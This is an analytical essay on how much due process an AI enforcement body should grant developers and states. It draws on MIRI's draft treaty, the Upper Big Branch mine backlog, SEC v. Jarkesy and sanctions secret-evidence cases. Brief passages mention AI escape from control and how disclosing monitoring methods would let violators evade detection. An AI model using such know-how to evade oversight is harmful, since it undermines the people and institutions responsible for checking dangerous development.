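# Does strong due process help or hinder enforcement against catastrophic AI risk?

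## What is due process, and what would a body guarding against AI catastrophe decide?

Due process is the set of procedural protections that an authority owes to someone it acts against: notice, evidence, a hearing, an impartial decider, reasons and review. Tax offices, food inspectors and competition regulators all work under such rules. Several groups of researchers want an enforcement body for AI, a national or international authority with the power to stop or punish dangerous development or deployment. Whoever designs one must decide how much protection it owes to companies and countries, including how fully it has to hear them before it acts.

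Suppose such a body is monitoring a large training run, the computation that sets an AI model's internal parameters, often over weeks or months. Interim tests suggest that the partly trained model could help someone design a pathogen, and the body wants the chips switched off tonight. The developer says that the testers misread their own results and that stopping would cost it millions. It asks to see the data and respond before any shutdown. The run will continue if the body hears the developer first, but if the body acts immediately, it may shut down a harmless project because of a bad test.

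### The parts of due process

Due process consists of several protections, and an authority can grant a target some without the others. Notice means telling the target what the authority suspects and intends to do. Disclosure means showing the target the evidence, in full or in summary, or showing it only to the target's outside lawyers and experts. A hearing is any real chance to answer, whether through a week of witness testimony or a letter due within days. An impartial decider has no stake in the result, which usually rules out the investigator who opened the case. Reasons for the decision let the target work out what it would have to change or contest. On appeal, someone else reviews the decision.

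Suspensive effect, the rule that an order does not bind while an appeal against it is pending, deserves more attention than it gets. It largely determines whether an order can stop a training run. Under the rule, a developer that appeals can keep training until the judges decide, and may finish the run by then. Otherwise, the run stays stopped during the appeal.

Protections also differ in timing. The target may be heard before a measure takes effect or afterwards. One body might give an hour's notice, cut the power and then open its whole file to an outside panel within the week. Another might argue with the developer for three months before acting and then allow no appeal. Both give some due process. Only protections that come before the measure, and appeals that suspend it, cause delay while a dangerous run continues, so an official can write up the reasons the next morning without slowing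 the body down.

### From a request for information to a ban

An enforcement body would do several things, including stopping training runs, and a mistake would do much more harm in some of these than in others.

| Decision | What it costs an innocent target | What a later hearing can give back |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Staff time, and some risk that trade secrets leak | Little to give back, unless a secret has leaked, and then nothing can |
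| Access for testing or inspection | Engineers' time; outsiders see code, data or the model itself | As above |
| Interim order (a temporary order to stop or restrict an activity while the body decides the case) | Idle chips, a late release, customers who go elsewhere | Permission to resume, though not the lost weeks |
| Fine | Money and reputation | The money, with interest |
| Loss of a licence or of hardware | The ability to do the work at all | The licence, and chips that have aged in the meantime |
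| Permanent ban | The whole line of business | Very little once staff and investors have left |

An interim order that stopped a large data centre for thirty days would waste about $6.4 million of hardware, if its chips have four useful years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts the price of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, at about $500,000. It calls a data centre large from 10,000 H100s, which would cost about $310 million. The owner would also pay wages and lose customers, but would lose less if the chips could be put to other work. The lost time could well be more damaging than the lost money. Scher and colleagues guessed that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up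 in around six months, so a leading developer that the body wrongly stopped for half a year might restart with no lead.

All this assumes that the target is a firm. A firm is subject to a legal system that can fine it, cut off its power and perhaps compensate it if an order to stop turns out to be a mistake. A state joins the regime by treaty and can leave it, and no bailiff can collect a fine from it. The tools that work against states are mostly trade restrictions and sanctions, with force as the last resort, and they harm people and companies that had no part in the breach. Process for states is therefore much like diplomacy. The body requests clarification, sets a deadline for the reply and holds consultations if the reply is unsatisfactory.

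### Two ways to be wrong

An enforcement body can make two kinds of error. A wrongful stop is a measure against a target that was neither in breach nor dangerous, and a missed violation is a real breach that the body fails to stop. Lowering the standard of proof, meaning how sure the decider must be before acting, leads to more wrongful stops but fewer missed violations. Only better evidence can reduce both at once, and in AI the evidence is poor. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the treaty proposal, Scher (2025) named the difficulty of telling benign AI activity from dangerous activity as one of the main obstacles to verifying compliance.

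Rule-writers can avoid part of this problem by banning something easy to count. The MIRI draft prohibits any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, and the usual measure of a run's size). Under the draft, unauthorised development above the limits is presumed to be an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. There would be little to discuss at a hearing about such a run beyond how many operations it used. The drawback is that a harmless run above the limit is still a breach, so stopping it doesn't count as an error. When a rule depends on judgement, as when an inspector has to decide whether a model's behaviour is worrying, the developer has far more to contest and the body has more to learn from the developer's answer.

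The Supreme Court set out American law's standard test for weighing a proposed safeguard in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge was receiving disability benefits when a state agency concluded from medical reports that he had recovered. The agency sent him its reasons, offered him access to his file and invited a written reply. His payments then stopped. He could have a full hearing with witnesses afterwards, but a decision typically took more than a year. Eldridge argued that the Constitution entitled him to the hearing before his payments stopped.

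The Court weighed three factors: the private interest at stake; the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how far an added safeguard would reduce it; and the public interest, including the burden of the safeguard. It ruled against Eldridge. Disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on poverty, so the Court thought a gap in payments was less likely to ruin him than a welfare recipient. With doctors' reports to rely on, an oral hearing would correct fairly little, hearings for everyone would be expensive, and he could recover the missed money if he won later. Eldridge was therefore entitled to notice, disclosure and a chance to answer in writing before his benefits stopped, but to an oral hearing only afterward.

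The test binds American authorities alone, and courts rarely put figures into it, but its logic fits on a line. An added safeguard is worth having when

Δe × L > C

where Δe is the fall in the chance of a wrongful stop, L is what a wrongful stop costs the target, and C is what the safeguard costs the public, including any harm that the delay lets happen. Take invented numbers. A prior hearing cuts the chance of a wrongful stop from 10% to 4%, and a wrongful stop costs the developer $50 million, so the hearing is worth $3 million. Suppose the delay also adds a one in 100,000 chance of a disaster that does a trillion dollars of damage. That is an expected cost of $10 million, and the hearing fails the test. If the added chance is one in a million, the cost drops to $1 million and the hearing passes. Nobody can currently measure a probability of that kind to within a factor of ten, which is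 a large part of why people who accept the same test disagree about the answer.

### What the proposals provide

No international body holds such powers over AI, but national and regional authorities hold some of them. The European Union has an enforcement procedure for its AI law, and in 2026 the United States government acted against the developer Anthropic before hearing its side. At the international level there are only proposals, which cover how to detect a violation in much more detail than how to hear the accused.

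In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states, while national regulators would license firms. In one version, licensing would cover frontier models above 10^24 operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 high-end chips. Violations would lead to penalties and loss of licence. The home regulator would therefore make decisions about a firm, and national law would determine whether the firm gets a hearing or an appeal, because the proposal lets governments choose their own mechanism.

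The organisation would also judge whether a country's laws and its capacity to enforce them meet the standard, and other members would refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country. The design gives a country about to lose its certificate no hearing and no appeal, so it also has no rule on whether an appeal would pause the decision. It does offer help. Trager and colleagues point to the aviation regime, where a critical audit of the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016 led other countries to send experts and train its staff. They also describe a stronger option, in which a country must write the trade restrictions into its own law before it can be certified, so that enforcement happens by default and avoiding it takes political effort. This would make the regime harder to evade, though they warn that it would take more political will to launch and could unravel if a key state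 left. It would also mean that a mistaken decertification took effect in every member's market at once, harming firms that had complied with every rule and had not been accused of anything.

The MIRI draft is far more detailed. Its Executive Council begins with two members, the United States and China, and makes proactive decisions by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body sits under the Council, which appoints its Director-General and can recall them. Training runs using between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and either side can withhold it. If monitoring then finds worrying capabilities or behaviour, the Technical Body can order a pause until it deems the run safe.

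The article that creates this pause, which is the decision in the opening example, does not require a hearing or reasons, set a time limit or allow an appeal. The draft places more limits on other powers. If the Director-General changes a compute threshold in an emergency, the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. A surprise inspection requires the Council's consensus and the inspected country's approval of the inspectors, and no country can face more than twenty a year. The closest thing to a review of a pause is the veto that each Council member holds over the Technical Body's decisions. American and Chinese developers could lobby their own governments to use it, but French and Indian developers would have to persuade another country's government.

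In disputes between states, a country with a concern notifies the country it suspects, which must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that doesn't resolve the concern, the Council can call closed technical sessions and adjudicate. If it finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to air strikes. Scher and colleagues modelled these steps on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for a reply. They chose short deadlines in the hope that countries would wait for a ruling before acting alone. They note that the Convention also encourages states to take disputes to the International Court of Justice, but their own dispute article includes neither that step nor any other appeal from the Council.

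A country with "credible evidence" that someone is building superintelligence, or is about to, may take necessary and proportionate action without waiting for the Council. It must publish what it is targeting and when it will stop as soon as security permits, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. This review is close to the barest form of a later hearing. The draft does not make clear whether a finding of misuse counts as a proactive decision. If it does, it needs consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues call their text an illustration, expect experts and negotiators to rework it, and leave much of the detail to annexes that do not yet exist.

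*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent superintelligence for twenty years, first through national and then through international laws and institutions. According to *Local Detours on A Narrow Path*, a critique of the plan, national regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making" would run the licensing and allow deployment only with a valid safety case, so the developer would have to show that its system is safe. That independence is a step towards an impartial decider. This short summary does not cover hearings, appeals or whether a challenge would suspend a decision. In the online discussion of *A Narrow Path*, one reader noted that a compute provider or developer "can be called upon" to shut a model down in an emergency, and worried that companies would hesitate because the shutdown would hurt them. The reader suggested giving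 the regulator the switch and letting companies sue for damages if it used the switch needlessly. The regulator could then act without a prior hearing, a challenge would not suspend the shutdown, and the company would be heard later, when it sued for damages.

The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes a political council, a scientific commission, a standards agency, a joint laboratory, and an adjudication mechanism to settle disputes among these bodies.

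### The two views

People who want the body to move fast argue that wrongly stopping a developer is a smaller error than failing to stop a catastrophe. A wrongful stop costs money, which the body can repay, but nobody could be compensated after a catastrophe, and on MIRI's account a single escape from control anywhere would be enough to cause one. Every protection that applies before the body acts can also help a violator. Notice gives a violator time to copy the model and move it. Disclosure shows later violators how the body detects violations, and may spread the dangerous knowledge itself. A developer with good lawyers can use strategic litigation, contesting an order only to delay it, and if a training run needs six more weeks, a six-week delay is enough to finish it. On this view, a body that must win its case before acting will tend to act too late to prevent the model from being built.

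The opposing view is that due process helps enforcement, because such a body could see little on its own. It would depend on developers to declare their runs and open their code, and on states to let inspectors in. Much of that cannot be forced, so the regime depends on voluntary compliance, meaning obedience for reasons other than the expected penalty. People comply more readily with an authority whose procedures they think are fair. The developer also knows its own run better than any inspector does, so asking it is often the quickest way to find out that a test went wrong. Speed matters because inspectors occupied with a harmless run are not looking at a dangerous one elsewhere. Scher and colleagues expect that a halt may have to last decades, but their draft lets any member leave on twelve months' notice, and a few wrongful stops against a powerful country's best company might be enough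 to make that country leave. They also mention overzealous actors who could impose misguided restrictions, and Trager and colleagues want safeguards against members who would use the organisation for political ends. Such members would be attracted by a power to shut down a competitor's data centre without having to explain why.

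## How much do hearings and appeals delay enforcement?

A firm that receives an order to stop can obey it or contest it, and contesting can pay even when the firm expects to lose. Its expected gain from a contest is

m × t + p × F − c

where m is the monthly profit from continuing, t is the number of months the contest wins, p is the chance of winning, F is the penalty that a win would avoid, and c is the legal cost. Take invented numbers again. A developer earns $100 million a month from a model that an enforcement body has ordered off the market. An appeal lasts 12 months and costs $20 million. If the appeal has suspensive effect, the developer earns $1.2 billion during the delay and clears $1.18 billion with no chance of winning at all. It would break even if the appeal held the order off for six days. A fine big enough to deter it would have to be about as large as the profit from the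 delay.

If an appeal doesn't suspend the order, the first term is zero. A firm facing a $50 million penalty would then need a 40% chance of winning to justify $20 million in costs. Winning would also let it restart the model, which is worth $100 million for every month the order would otherwise have lasted, so a firm with a fairly weak case might still appeal. But the model stays off during the appeal, so the firm now wants a quick ruling rather than a slow one. The drawback is that an innocent developer also loses $1.2 billion if the appeal takes a year.

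### Contested citations in American mines

American mine safety shows what happens when thousands of firms face this kind of choice at once. On 5 April 2010, methane ignited in the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia and set off a coal-dust explosion that killed 29 miners. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal agency that inspects mines and proposes fines, had cited the mine for 684 violations in the previous 18 months. In its internal review, MSHA (2012) found that 366 of the mine's violations, with nearly $1.2 million in proposed fines, were still awaiting a decision on the day of the explosion. The oldest dated from June 2006.

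A mine operator can contest a citation before an independent tribunal, the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission. Contesting a citation postpones the fine, but the operator must still fix the hazard by the inspector's deadline. Until 2013, it also postponed a much harsher measure, the "pattern of violations" notice, which Congress created in 1977 for mines with repeated serious violations. Once a mine is on notice, the operator must respond to each new serious violation by pulling miners out of the affected area until the problem is fixed. The notice ends only when inspectors inspect the whole mine and find no serious violation.

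Congress left MSHA to define a pattern of violations. In 1990 the agency decided to count only final citations, those the operator had accepted or could no longer contest. It also promised operators a warning and time to improve before any notice. The statute required none of this. Some commenters predicted that operators would contest every serious citation, but MSHA answered that proper notice was "of paramount importance" for such a drastic measure. Under these rules, MSHA had still never successfully used its pattern-of-violations authority by 2010, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations Authority* (2010).

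Contests were still rare in 2005. Then three mine disasters in 2006 led Congress to pay for more inspectors and raise some fines, and MSHA raised most of the others. Joseph Main, the head of MSHA, described what followed to the House Committee on Education and Labor in February 2010, six weeks before the explosion. The figures below cover all kinds of mine and come from his testimony in *Reducing the Growing Backlog of Contested Mine Safety Cases* (2010).

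| Year | Violations cited | Share contested | Share of proposed fines contested | Citations newly contested | Citations that became final after a contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 128,000 | 6% | 29% | 7,200 | 7,182 |
| 2006 | 140,000 | 7% | 35% | 10,036 | 6,071 |
| 2007 | 145,000 | 15% | 54% | 19,546 | 7,574 |
| 2008 | 174,000 | 24% | 69% | 46,792 | 13,456 |
| 2009 | 175,000 | 27% | 66% | 46,526 | 20,393 |

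In the last four of those years, operators contested about 75,000 more citations than the system resolved. By the time of the hearing, about 16,000 cases were pending, covering some 82,000 violations and $210 million in fines. The commission had ten judges, whose average docket had grown from 176 cases to 746. A contested case took 374 days from citation to resolution if it ended in 2006, and 587 days if it ended in 2009. Public Citizen's *Congress, Obama Urged to Address Mountain of Unheard Mining Safety Cases* (2009), a press release from a consumer advocacy group, reported officials' estimate that the 13,000 cases then pending would take at least five years to clear, even if no new ones arrived. George Miller, who chaired the hearing, cited an MSHA estimate that 48 mines with more than 6,000 miners would probably have faced tougher sanctions without the backlog.

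### Why the contests multiplied

Operators contested the violations with larger fines more often, roughly as the arithmetic predicts. They contested 31% of coal violations in early 2010, but those violations carried 71% of the proposed fines. At Upper Big Branch the figures were 41% and 92%. Dennis O'Dell, safety director of the miners' union, told the insurance trade outlet Claims Journal (2010) that mining firms won average reductions of 47% after years of appeals. That figure comes from an opponent of the firms, and it could mean that inspectors had set the fines too high or that the government's lawyers accepted low settlements to reduce their caseload.

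The average fine in the backlog was only about $2,600, so a 47% cut would save around $1,200, which pays for little of a lawyer's time. Contesting hundreds of such citations makes more sense if the operator also wants the delay. Main told the House Committee on Education and Labor that he believed some operators were contesting citations to put off a pattern finding. Ten corporations accounted for 39% of the contested violations in the backlog, while most operators filed no contests.

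The industry denied stalling. It claimed that inspectors were overreaching and that companies had little choice but to contest, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Funds Offered to Trim FMSHRC Backlog* (2010). Glenn Thompson, the senior Republican at the House hearing, blamed MSHA for suspending most of the informal conferences where operators could discuss a citation before the agency set the fine. The suspension, in February 2008, left a formal contest as the main way to be heard.

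The timing suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Coal operators contested 9% of the violations that inspectors cited in 2006 and 26% of those cited in 2007, before the change. (MSHA proposes fines some time after the citation, so operators may not have contested some of the 2007 violations until 2008.) But Thompson was probably right in part. When MSHA tried early conferences again in three districts in 2010, its evaluation concluded that they could reduce contested violations by 17%. Perhaps a sixth of the contests, then, came from operators who would have settled at a short conference before the fine, without the government having to go through a long hearing afterwards.

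Strategic litigation can fill a tribunal's docket, but how long each case then waits depends largely on how many judges and lawyers the government pays for. In the MSHA district that included Upper Big Branch, three staff members handled the bulk of contested citations both in 2006, when 339 were pending, and in April 2010, when 19,618 were. In July 2010 Congress gave the Labor Department an initial $18.2 million to reduce the backlog and help pay for the disaster investigation. The department and the commission targeted about 66,000 old contested violations, and by November 2011 only about 15,000 of them remained.

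### Did the delay matter at Upper Big Branch?

Contests alone don't explain why the deadly Upper Big Branch mine stayed open. MSHA warned the mine in December 2007 that it was developing a pattern of violations. Inspectors were finding 11.6 serious violations there per 100 inspection hours, compared with 6.19 in underground coal mines generally. The mine had until the end of March 2008 to cut its rate by 30%. It cut the rate by 51% and avoided a pattern notice.

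The mine would have qualified for another warning in the autumn of 2009, but a computer error caused MSHA's screening program to miss eight of its citations. The operator had not contested any of the eight, which were final but unpaid, so hearings and appeals did not cause the omission.

Labor Secretary Hilda Solis argued that the error made no difference to the disaster. In the Department of Labor's *Statement of US Secretary of Labor Hilda L. Solis* (2010), she said that a warning would have given the mine 90 days to improve, and that its serious violations fell by nearly 65% in the last quarter of 2009 anyway, so it would have escaped the notice again. She was defending her own department, and the improvement she cited looks unconvincing. In January and March 2010, inspectors issued three more orders at the mine for breaches of its ventilation plan that they judged could kill someone.

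Contested citations also mattered. According to Claims Journal's *Computer Error Kept West Virginia Mine from Receiving Safety Warning* (2010), MSHA officials conceded that Upper Big Branch would have shown a pattern of violations if the agency had counted all of the mine's contested citations. But counting them would have produced only a warning unless MSHA had also dropped its promise of time to improve. The mine had already brought its numbers down for a quarter when it needed to, so the improvement period may have protected it from enforcement at least as much as the contests did.

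Much of the agency's slowness was unrelated to due process. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General found that managers had capped the number of mines each field office could put forward for a warning, because monitoring those mines took so much work. Ten mines avoided warnings because of the cap. At Upper Big Branch, eight orders met the criteria for review as "flagrant" violations, which carry fines of up to $220,000, but the district office sent none of them to headquarters.

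MSHA's laboratory was also slow. On 15 March 2010 an inspector collected samples at Upper Big Branch to check whether the operator had spread enough rock dust, the powdered limestone that stops coal dust from exploding. The laboratory finished testing them on 7 April, two days after coal dust had carried the explosion through the mine. The results led to a citation for a serious violation.

MSHA concluded that the backlog had not affected how inspectors examined the mine or wrote citations, but had impeded the use of stronger powers such as the pattern notice. MSHA was reviewing itself and had reasons to be lenient, but its conclusion fits the other evidence. Deaths in American mines fell from 76 in 2006 to a record low of 35 in 2009, while the backlog was growing fastest. The decline may have had other causes, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that contests had disabled enforcement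 generally. Contests delayed punishment and escalation, but the duty to repair took effect at once.

In January 2013 MSHA removed both of the limits it had set itself in 1990. It now counts citations when inspectors issue them, even if the operator contests them, and it can send a pattern notice without a prior warning. Operators can still contest both the citations and the notice. In the formula, this change removed most of m × t and left p × F unchanged.

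The change can lead to wrongful notices. Between 2007 and 2009, district managers recommended nine mines for a notice, and six avoided one because government lawyers or the commission downgraded some of the citations. Under the 2013 rule, a mine in that position could lose weeks of production before anyone corrected the record. The old rule also hindered enforcement somewhat less than its history suggests. In April 2011, with the final-citations limit still in place, MSHA put two coal mines on notice, and the power took full effect for the first time in its 33 years, mainly because the agency had begun trying to use it.

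### Slow rules and jury trials

Procedure may also slow the writing of the rules an enforcement body needs. Legal scholars who support the ossification thesis argue that courts, legislators and presidents have added so many requirements to American rulemaking (public comment, economic analysis, detailed answers to objections) that agencies take years to finish a rule or give up trying. The best-known statement of this thesis is Thomas McGarity's *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992).

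A long rulemaking isn't necessarily evidence that procedure caused the delay. MSHA's pattern rule took nearly 13 years, but public comment on the first proposal took only 60 days. The agency let more than four years pass before withdrawing that proposal, and another four before proposing a replacement. The inspector general blamed weak leadership, which had let the process stall while industry and unions fought over the rule.

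Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested the thesis on much larger samples. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010) examined federal rules from the early 1980s onwards, and *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) examined the Interior Department's rules from 1950 to 1990. They found some signs of slowing, but far less than the thesis predicts. Agencies kept issuing large numbers of rules, most of them fairly quickly. Richard Pierce replied in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012) that such samples consist mostly of minor, uncontested rules, whereas the thesis concerns the few that cost an industry a great deal.

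The workplace safety record supports him. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, calculated in 2012 that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration had taken more than seven years on average to produce a safety standard since 1981. It attributed part of the delay to procedural requirements and the demanding standard of judicial review. Rules about frontier AI would almost certainly be among the costly, contested ones. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a legal analysis of proposals to license AI models, expect due process claims to cause very little trouble. They see the constraints on agency rulemaking as the largest obstacle to licensing and warn that administrative procedure may be too slow for the pace of AI. If they are right, a legislature would save more time by writing the main limits into the statute, as the MIRI draft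 treaty does with its compute thresholds, than by cutting hearings for firms that break them.

Fines have become slower to collect in some fields since the Supreme Court decided *SEC v. Jarkesy* in 2024. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, had fined hedge-fund manager George Jarkesy and his firm $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before one of its own judges. The Court held that Jarkesy was entitled to a jury because the claim closely resembled the fraud suits that juries have traditionally heard. The SEC must now go to federal court for such penalties.

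The ruling probably delays the SEC less than it first appears to. The agency had already been moving contested fraud cases into court, and its in-house proceedings were not quick. The case against Jarkesy began in 2013, and the SEC did not issue its final order until 2020.

Other agencies have since had to defend their fines. The Federal Communications Commission fined the big mobile carriers in 2024 for mishandling customers' location data. In 2025 one federal appeals court relied on *Jarkesy* to throw out AT&T's $57 million fine, while two others upheld the fines on Verizon and T-Mobile. Those two courts reasoned that a carrier could refuse to pay and get a jury trial when the government sued to collect. The Supreme Court agreed in January 2026 to review the conflict.

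An AI enforcement body in the United States might fall outside *Jarkesy*. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Court allowed an agency to impose workplace safety fines without a jury because Congress had created duties that didn't exist in common law. *Jarkesy* left that decision standing, though the majority read it narrowly. Limits on training runs would be new duties of a similar kind. Even if *Jarkesy* applied, a jury trial would delay a fine, and a late fine still costs the firm most of what an early one would. Delay matters more for an order to stop a training run, which is worth very little if it arrives late, but *Jarkesy* concerned penalties, not such orders.

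### Eighteen months of AI progress

An average mine contest that ended in 2009 had lasted more than 19 months. Suppose that an appeal over an AI model takes 18. One common measure of progress is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the best models can complete at a given success rate. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and Anthropic (2026), in *When AI builds itself*, both estimated that this length doubles about every four months. Eighteen months would then contain four and a half doublings:

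2^(18/4) = 2^4.5 ≈ 23

If the best models could do one-hour tasks when the appeal began, they could do 23-hour tasks, about three working days, when it ended. If task length instead doubled every seven months, the average pace from 2019 to 2025, they could do tasks of about six hours by then.

A 23-fold increase in this measure during the proceedings doesn't mean that AI becomes 23 times more dangerous, because the measure comes mostly from software tasks, and a model that can work for longer isn't necessarily more willing or able to cause a catastrophe. Some dangers depend on a threshold, such as whether a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and the most advanced models might cross it in the first month of an appeal or not at all. The model in dispute also stays much the same unless its developer keeps training it, though better tools can get more out of it. METR, the research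 group that devised the measure, considers its readings above 16 hours unreliable, so it's uncertain whether the trend continues at the task lengths that matter most.

The calculation shows how quickly the subject of a case goes out of date. If the appeal suspends enforcement, the developer may have finished the disputed model and used it to help build the next one before the judges rule. The evidence will describe a system well behind the frontier, and a ruling on what that system could do may resolve little about what its successors can do.

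A developer that won its appeal after 18 months would have a model four and a half doublings behind its rivals' models, if they kept working at the same pace. A body that keeps its orders in force during appeals therefore owes developers a decision within weeks, and it would need enough judges and technical staff to deliver one.

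## Do advance notice and disclosure help a violator or leak dangerous information?

Tipping off the violator and spreading dangerous secrets are separate risks of a hearing, though opponents of strong due process often raise them together. A notice can be one sentence long and contain no secrets, and it helps a violator only until the measure takes effect. Disclosure can do harm years later, because other people can use what leaks. A body that acts without warning still has to decide afterwards how much of its evidence to disclose.

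### When a warning defeats the measure

Courts accept the tip-off argument most readily for asset freezes. In February 2004 the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs American financial sanctions, froze the money of the Al Haramain Islamic Foundation of Oregon, a charity it suspected of funding terrorism. OFAC gave no warning because an owner who hears of a freeze can empty the account first. The charity sued on other grounds but did not contest the lack of advance notice. Judge Graber (2012) wrote for the federal appeals court in *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. United States Department of the Treasury* that the risk of asset flight "almost certainly" justified the lack of notice. The European Union's top court accepted similar reasoning in the *Kadi* judgments on United Nations sanctions.

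The argument justified giving the charity no advance notice, but it did not justify OFAC's later silence about its reasons. OFAC gave no reasons for seven months. It specifically requested only one item, a copy of a Koran that the charity had distributed, so the charity wrongly guessed that the Korans were part of the problem. The charity also guessed, correctly, that OFAC was concerned about a donation of more than $150,000 for Chechnya. A press release then gave one of OFAC's three eventual reasons, but the charity did not learn the other two until 2008. The court held that withholding the reasons violated due process because OFAC had not tried to show that doing so protected national security.

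The court also held that OFAC should have obtained a warrant, though in an emergency it could freeze the money first and seek the warrant afterwards. The charity still lost its due process claim, because the judges, who had read the classified evidence, were confident that a fairer procedure would have led to the same decision. The Department of Justice (2012) told Congress that it would not ask the Supreme Court to review the ruling.

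In August 2026 another appeals court rejected a looser version of the tip-off argument. The Defense Department had put Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars, on a public list of Chinese military companies without hearing from it first. The department argued that companies with advance notice might spin off assets or conceal their owners. Judge Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, wrote that the department had to explain how notice would lead to such evasion in this case. Hesai was publicly traded, and the department had already listed it once, so a warning would have told it little. Garcia contrasted the case with an older one about the seizure of a yacht, which a warned owner could have sailed away, hidden or destroyed.

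The two rulings fit a simple expression for the expected cost of giving notice:

v × (q₁ − q₀) × H

Here v is the chance that the target is a violator, q₁ and q₀ are the chances that a violator escapes the measure with and without a warning, and H is the harm from an escape. With a bank account, q₁ is close to one and q₀ is close to zero. With Hesai, q₁ and q₀ were probably almost equal. An appeal to national security raises H, but a warning that doesn't change the odds of escape still adds no expected harm.

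### Which AI measures need surprise?

An order to stop a training run looks a lot like an asset freeze. A developer can copy the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because they are computer files. It can also resume training from a saved copy on other chips. That is harder, because a very large run needs thousands of chips, and a body that monitors large data centres might notice where the run restarts. So a warned violator would probably keep the model but have to pause training for a while. Even the five days that MIRI's draft treaty gives a suspected country to explain itself would be long enough to make copies.

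Surprise also has limits. A developer that expects trouble can store a second copy from the first day, which raises q₀ and makes keeping the order secret less valuable. Surprise helps the body most against a violator that hasn't prepared or hasn't yet realised that it is in breach.

Advance notice can undermine an inspection, as it can an asset freeze, because a warned developer can delete records. It can also undermine an order against publishing a model's weights. The developer could publish them before the order takes effect, and nobody can recall copies that others have downloaded.

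Users of a hosted public model, by contrast, send their requests to the developer's servers and never receive the weights, so the developer can still cut off access after a week's notice. The model might do harm during that week, and users might hurry to get what they want from it, but these risks come from the delay and would be the same if the developer were entirely honest. If the body fears that the developer will hide a copy, it needs an order covering the copies, because ending public access would not secure them.

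Some models run on the customer's own systems, where the developer may be unable to shut them down. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down its models once the department had deployed them. An order to the developer would be useless in that situation, so the body would have to direct its order to the customer. Whether to warn the customer first would depend on whether the customer could copy the model.

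### What would an AI case file hold?

The harm from disclosure depends on what gets out and on whether the target had it already.

| Material in the file | Does the target already have it? | Who suffers if it gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | The developer loses its main asset; the public is at risk if the model is dangerous |
| Security flaws in a model or data centre | Only the flaws it has found itself | The developer and its customers, until someone fixes the flaw |
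| Hazardous biological findings | It has the model, but perhaps not the testers' questions and results | The public |
| Monitoring methods | Usually not | The body and the states that rely on it, because later violators can evade detection |
| The developer's trade secrets | Yes | The developer, to the benefit of its rivals |

In sanctions and terrorism cases, the government mostly wants to hide evidence from the target. In an AI case, much of the evidence would come from the target, which would be the party most anxious to keep it secret. Showing a developer its own weights tells it nothing new. The weights could leak to somebody else, but that risk begins when the body collects them, whether or not it holds a hearing. The body could avoid most of this risk by testing the model on the developer's machines and filing only the results.

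It is harder to decide whether to disclose monitoring methods and hazardous findings. A collection of testers' questions about pathogens and the model's best answers might help a terrorist even without the model. But a developer that believed the body had made a mistake would most want to check the questions and the monitoring methods.

### Four ways to handle secret evidence

The least burdensome tool is an unclassified summary, which describes the secret evidence without revealing its sensitive parts. OFAC told the court in Oregon that it had so many targets that writing summaries would overwhelm it. The judges found this unrealistic, since few targets ever replied and OFAC had produced a three-page summary for another charity. But the body decides what a summary leaves out, and the target may learn that there is evidence of an illegal run without learning enough to show that the evidence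 is wrong. Graber accepted that sometimes even the subject of the evidence is too secret to summarise.

Judges can also read the evidence in private. This prevents an agency from winning just by asserting that it has proof, but the judge hears only one side's explanation of it. Graber cited an earlier ruling in which the court warned that few procedures are more likely to produce mistakes than relying on evidence the target never sees. A judge who reads that a model crossed a dangerous threshold might not know that the testers used a faulty scoring script, an error the developer's engineers might spot in minutes.

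A special advocate is a security-cleared lawyer who sees the secret evidence and argues for the target in closed hearings. Britain adopted the idea after the European Court of Human Rights pointed to a similar practice in Canada. The advocate can cross-examine the government's witnesses and press for more disclosure. The main drawback is the limit on communication with the target. vLex's *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* describes British rules under which the advocate may communicate with the target only before receiving the secret material, unless the court gives permission. Without that permission, an advocate who finds a suspicious payment in the file can't ask the target what it was for.

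Some of the strongest critics have been special advocates themselves. In their 2011 response to the British government's Justice and Security Green Paper, which proposed closed hearings in more civil cases, they called such hearings inherently unfair. They also complained that they had no practical way to call their own expert evidence. This would be a bigger problem in an AI case, where a lawyer without an independent expert could do little to contest a capability test.

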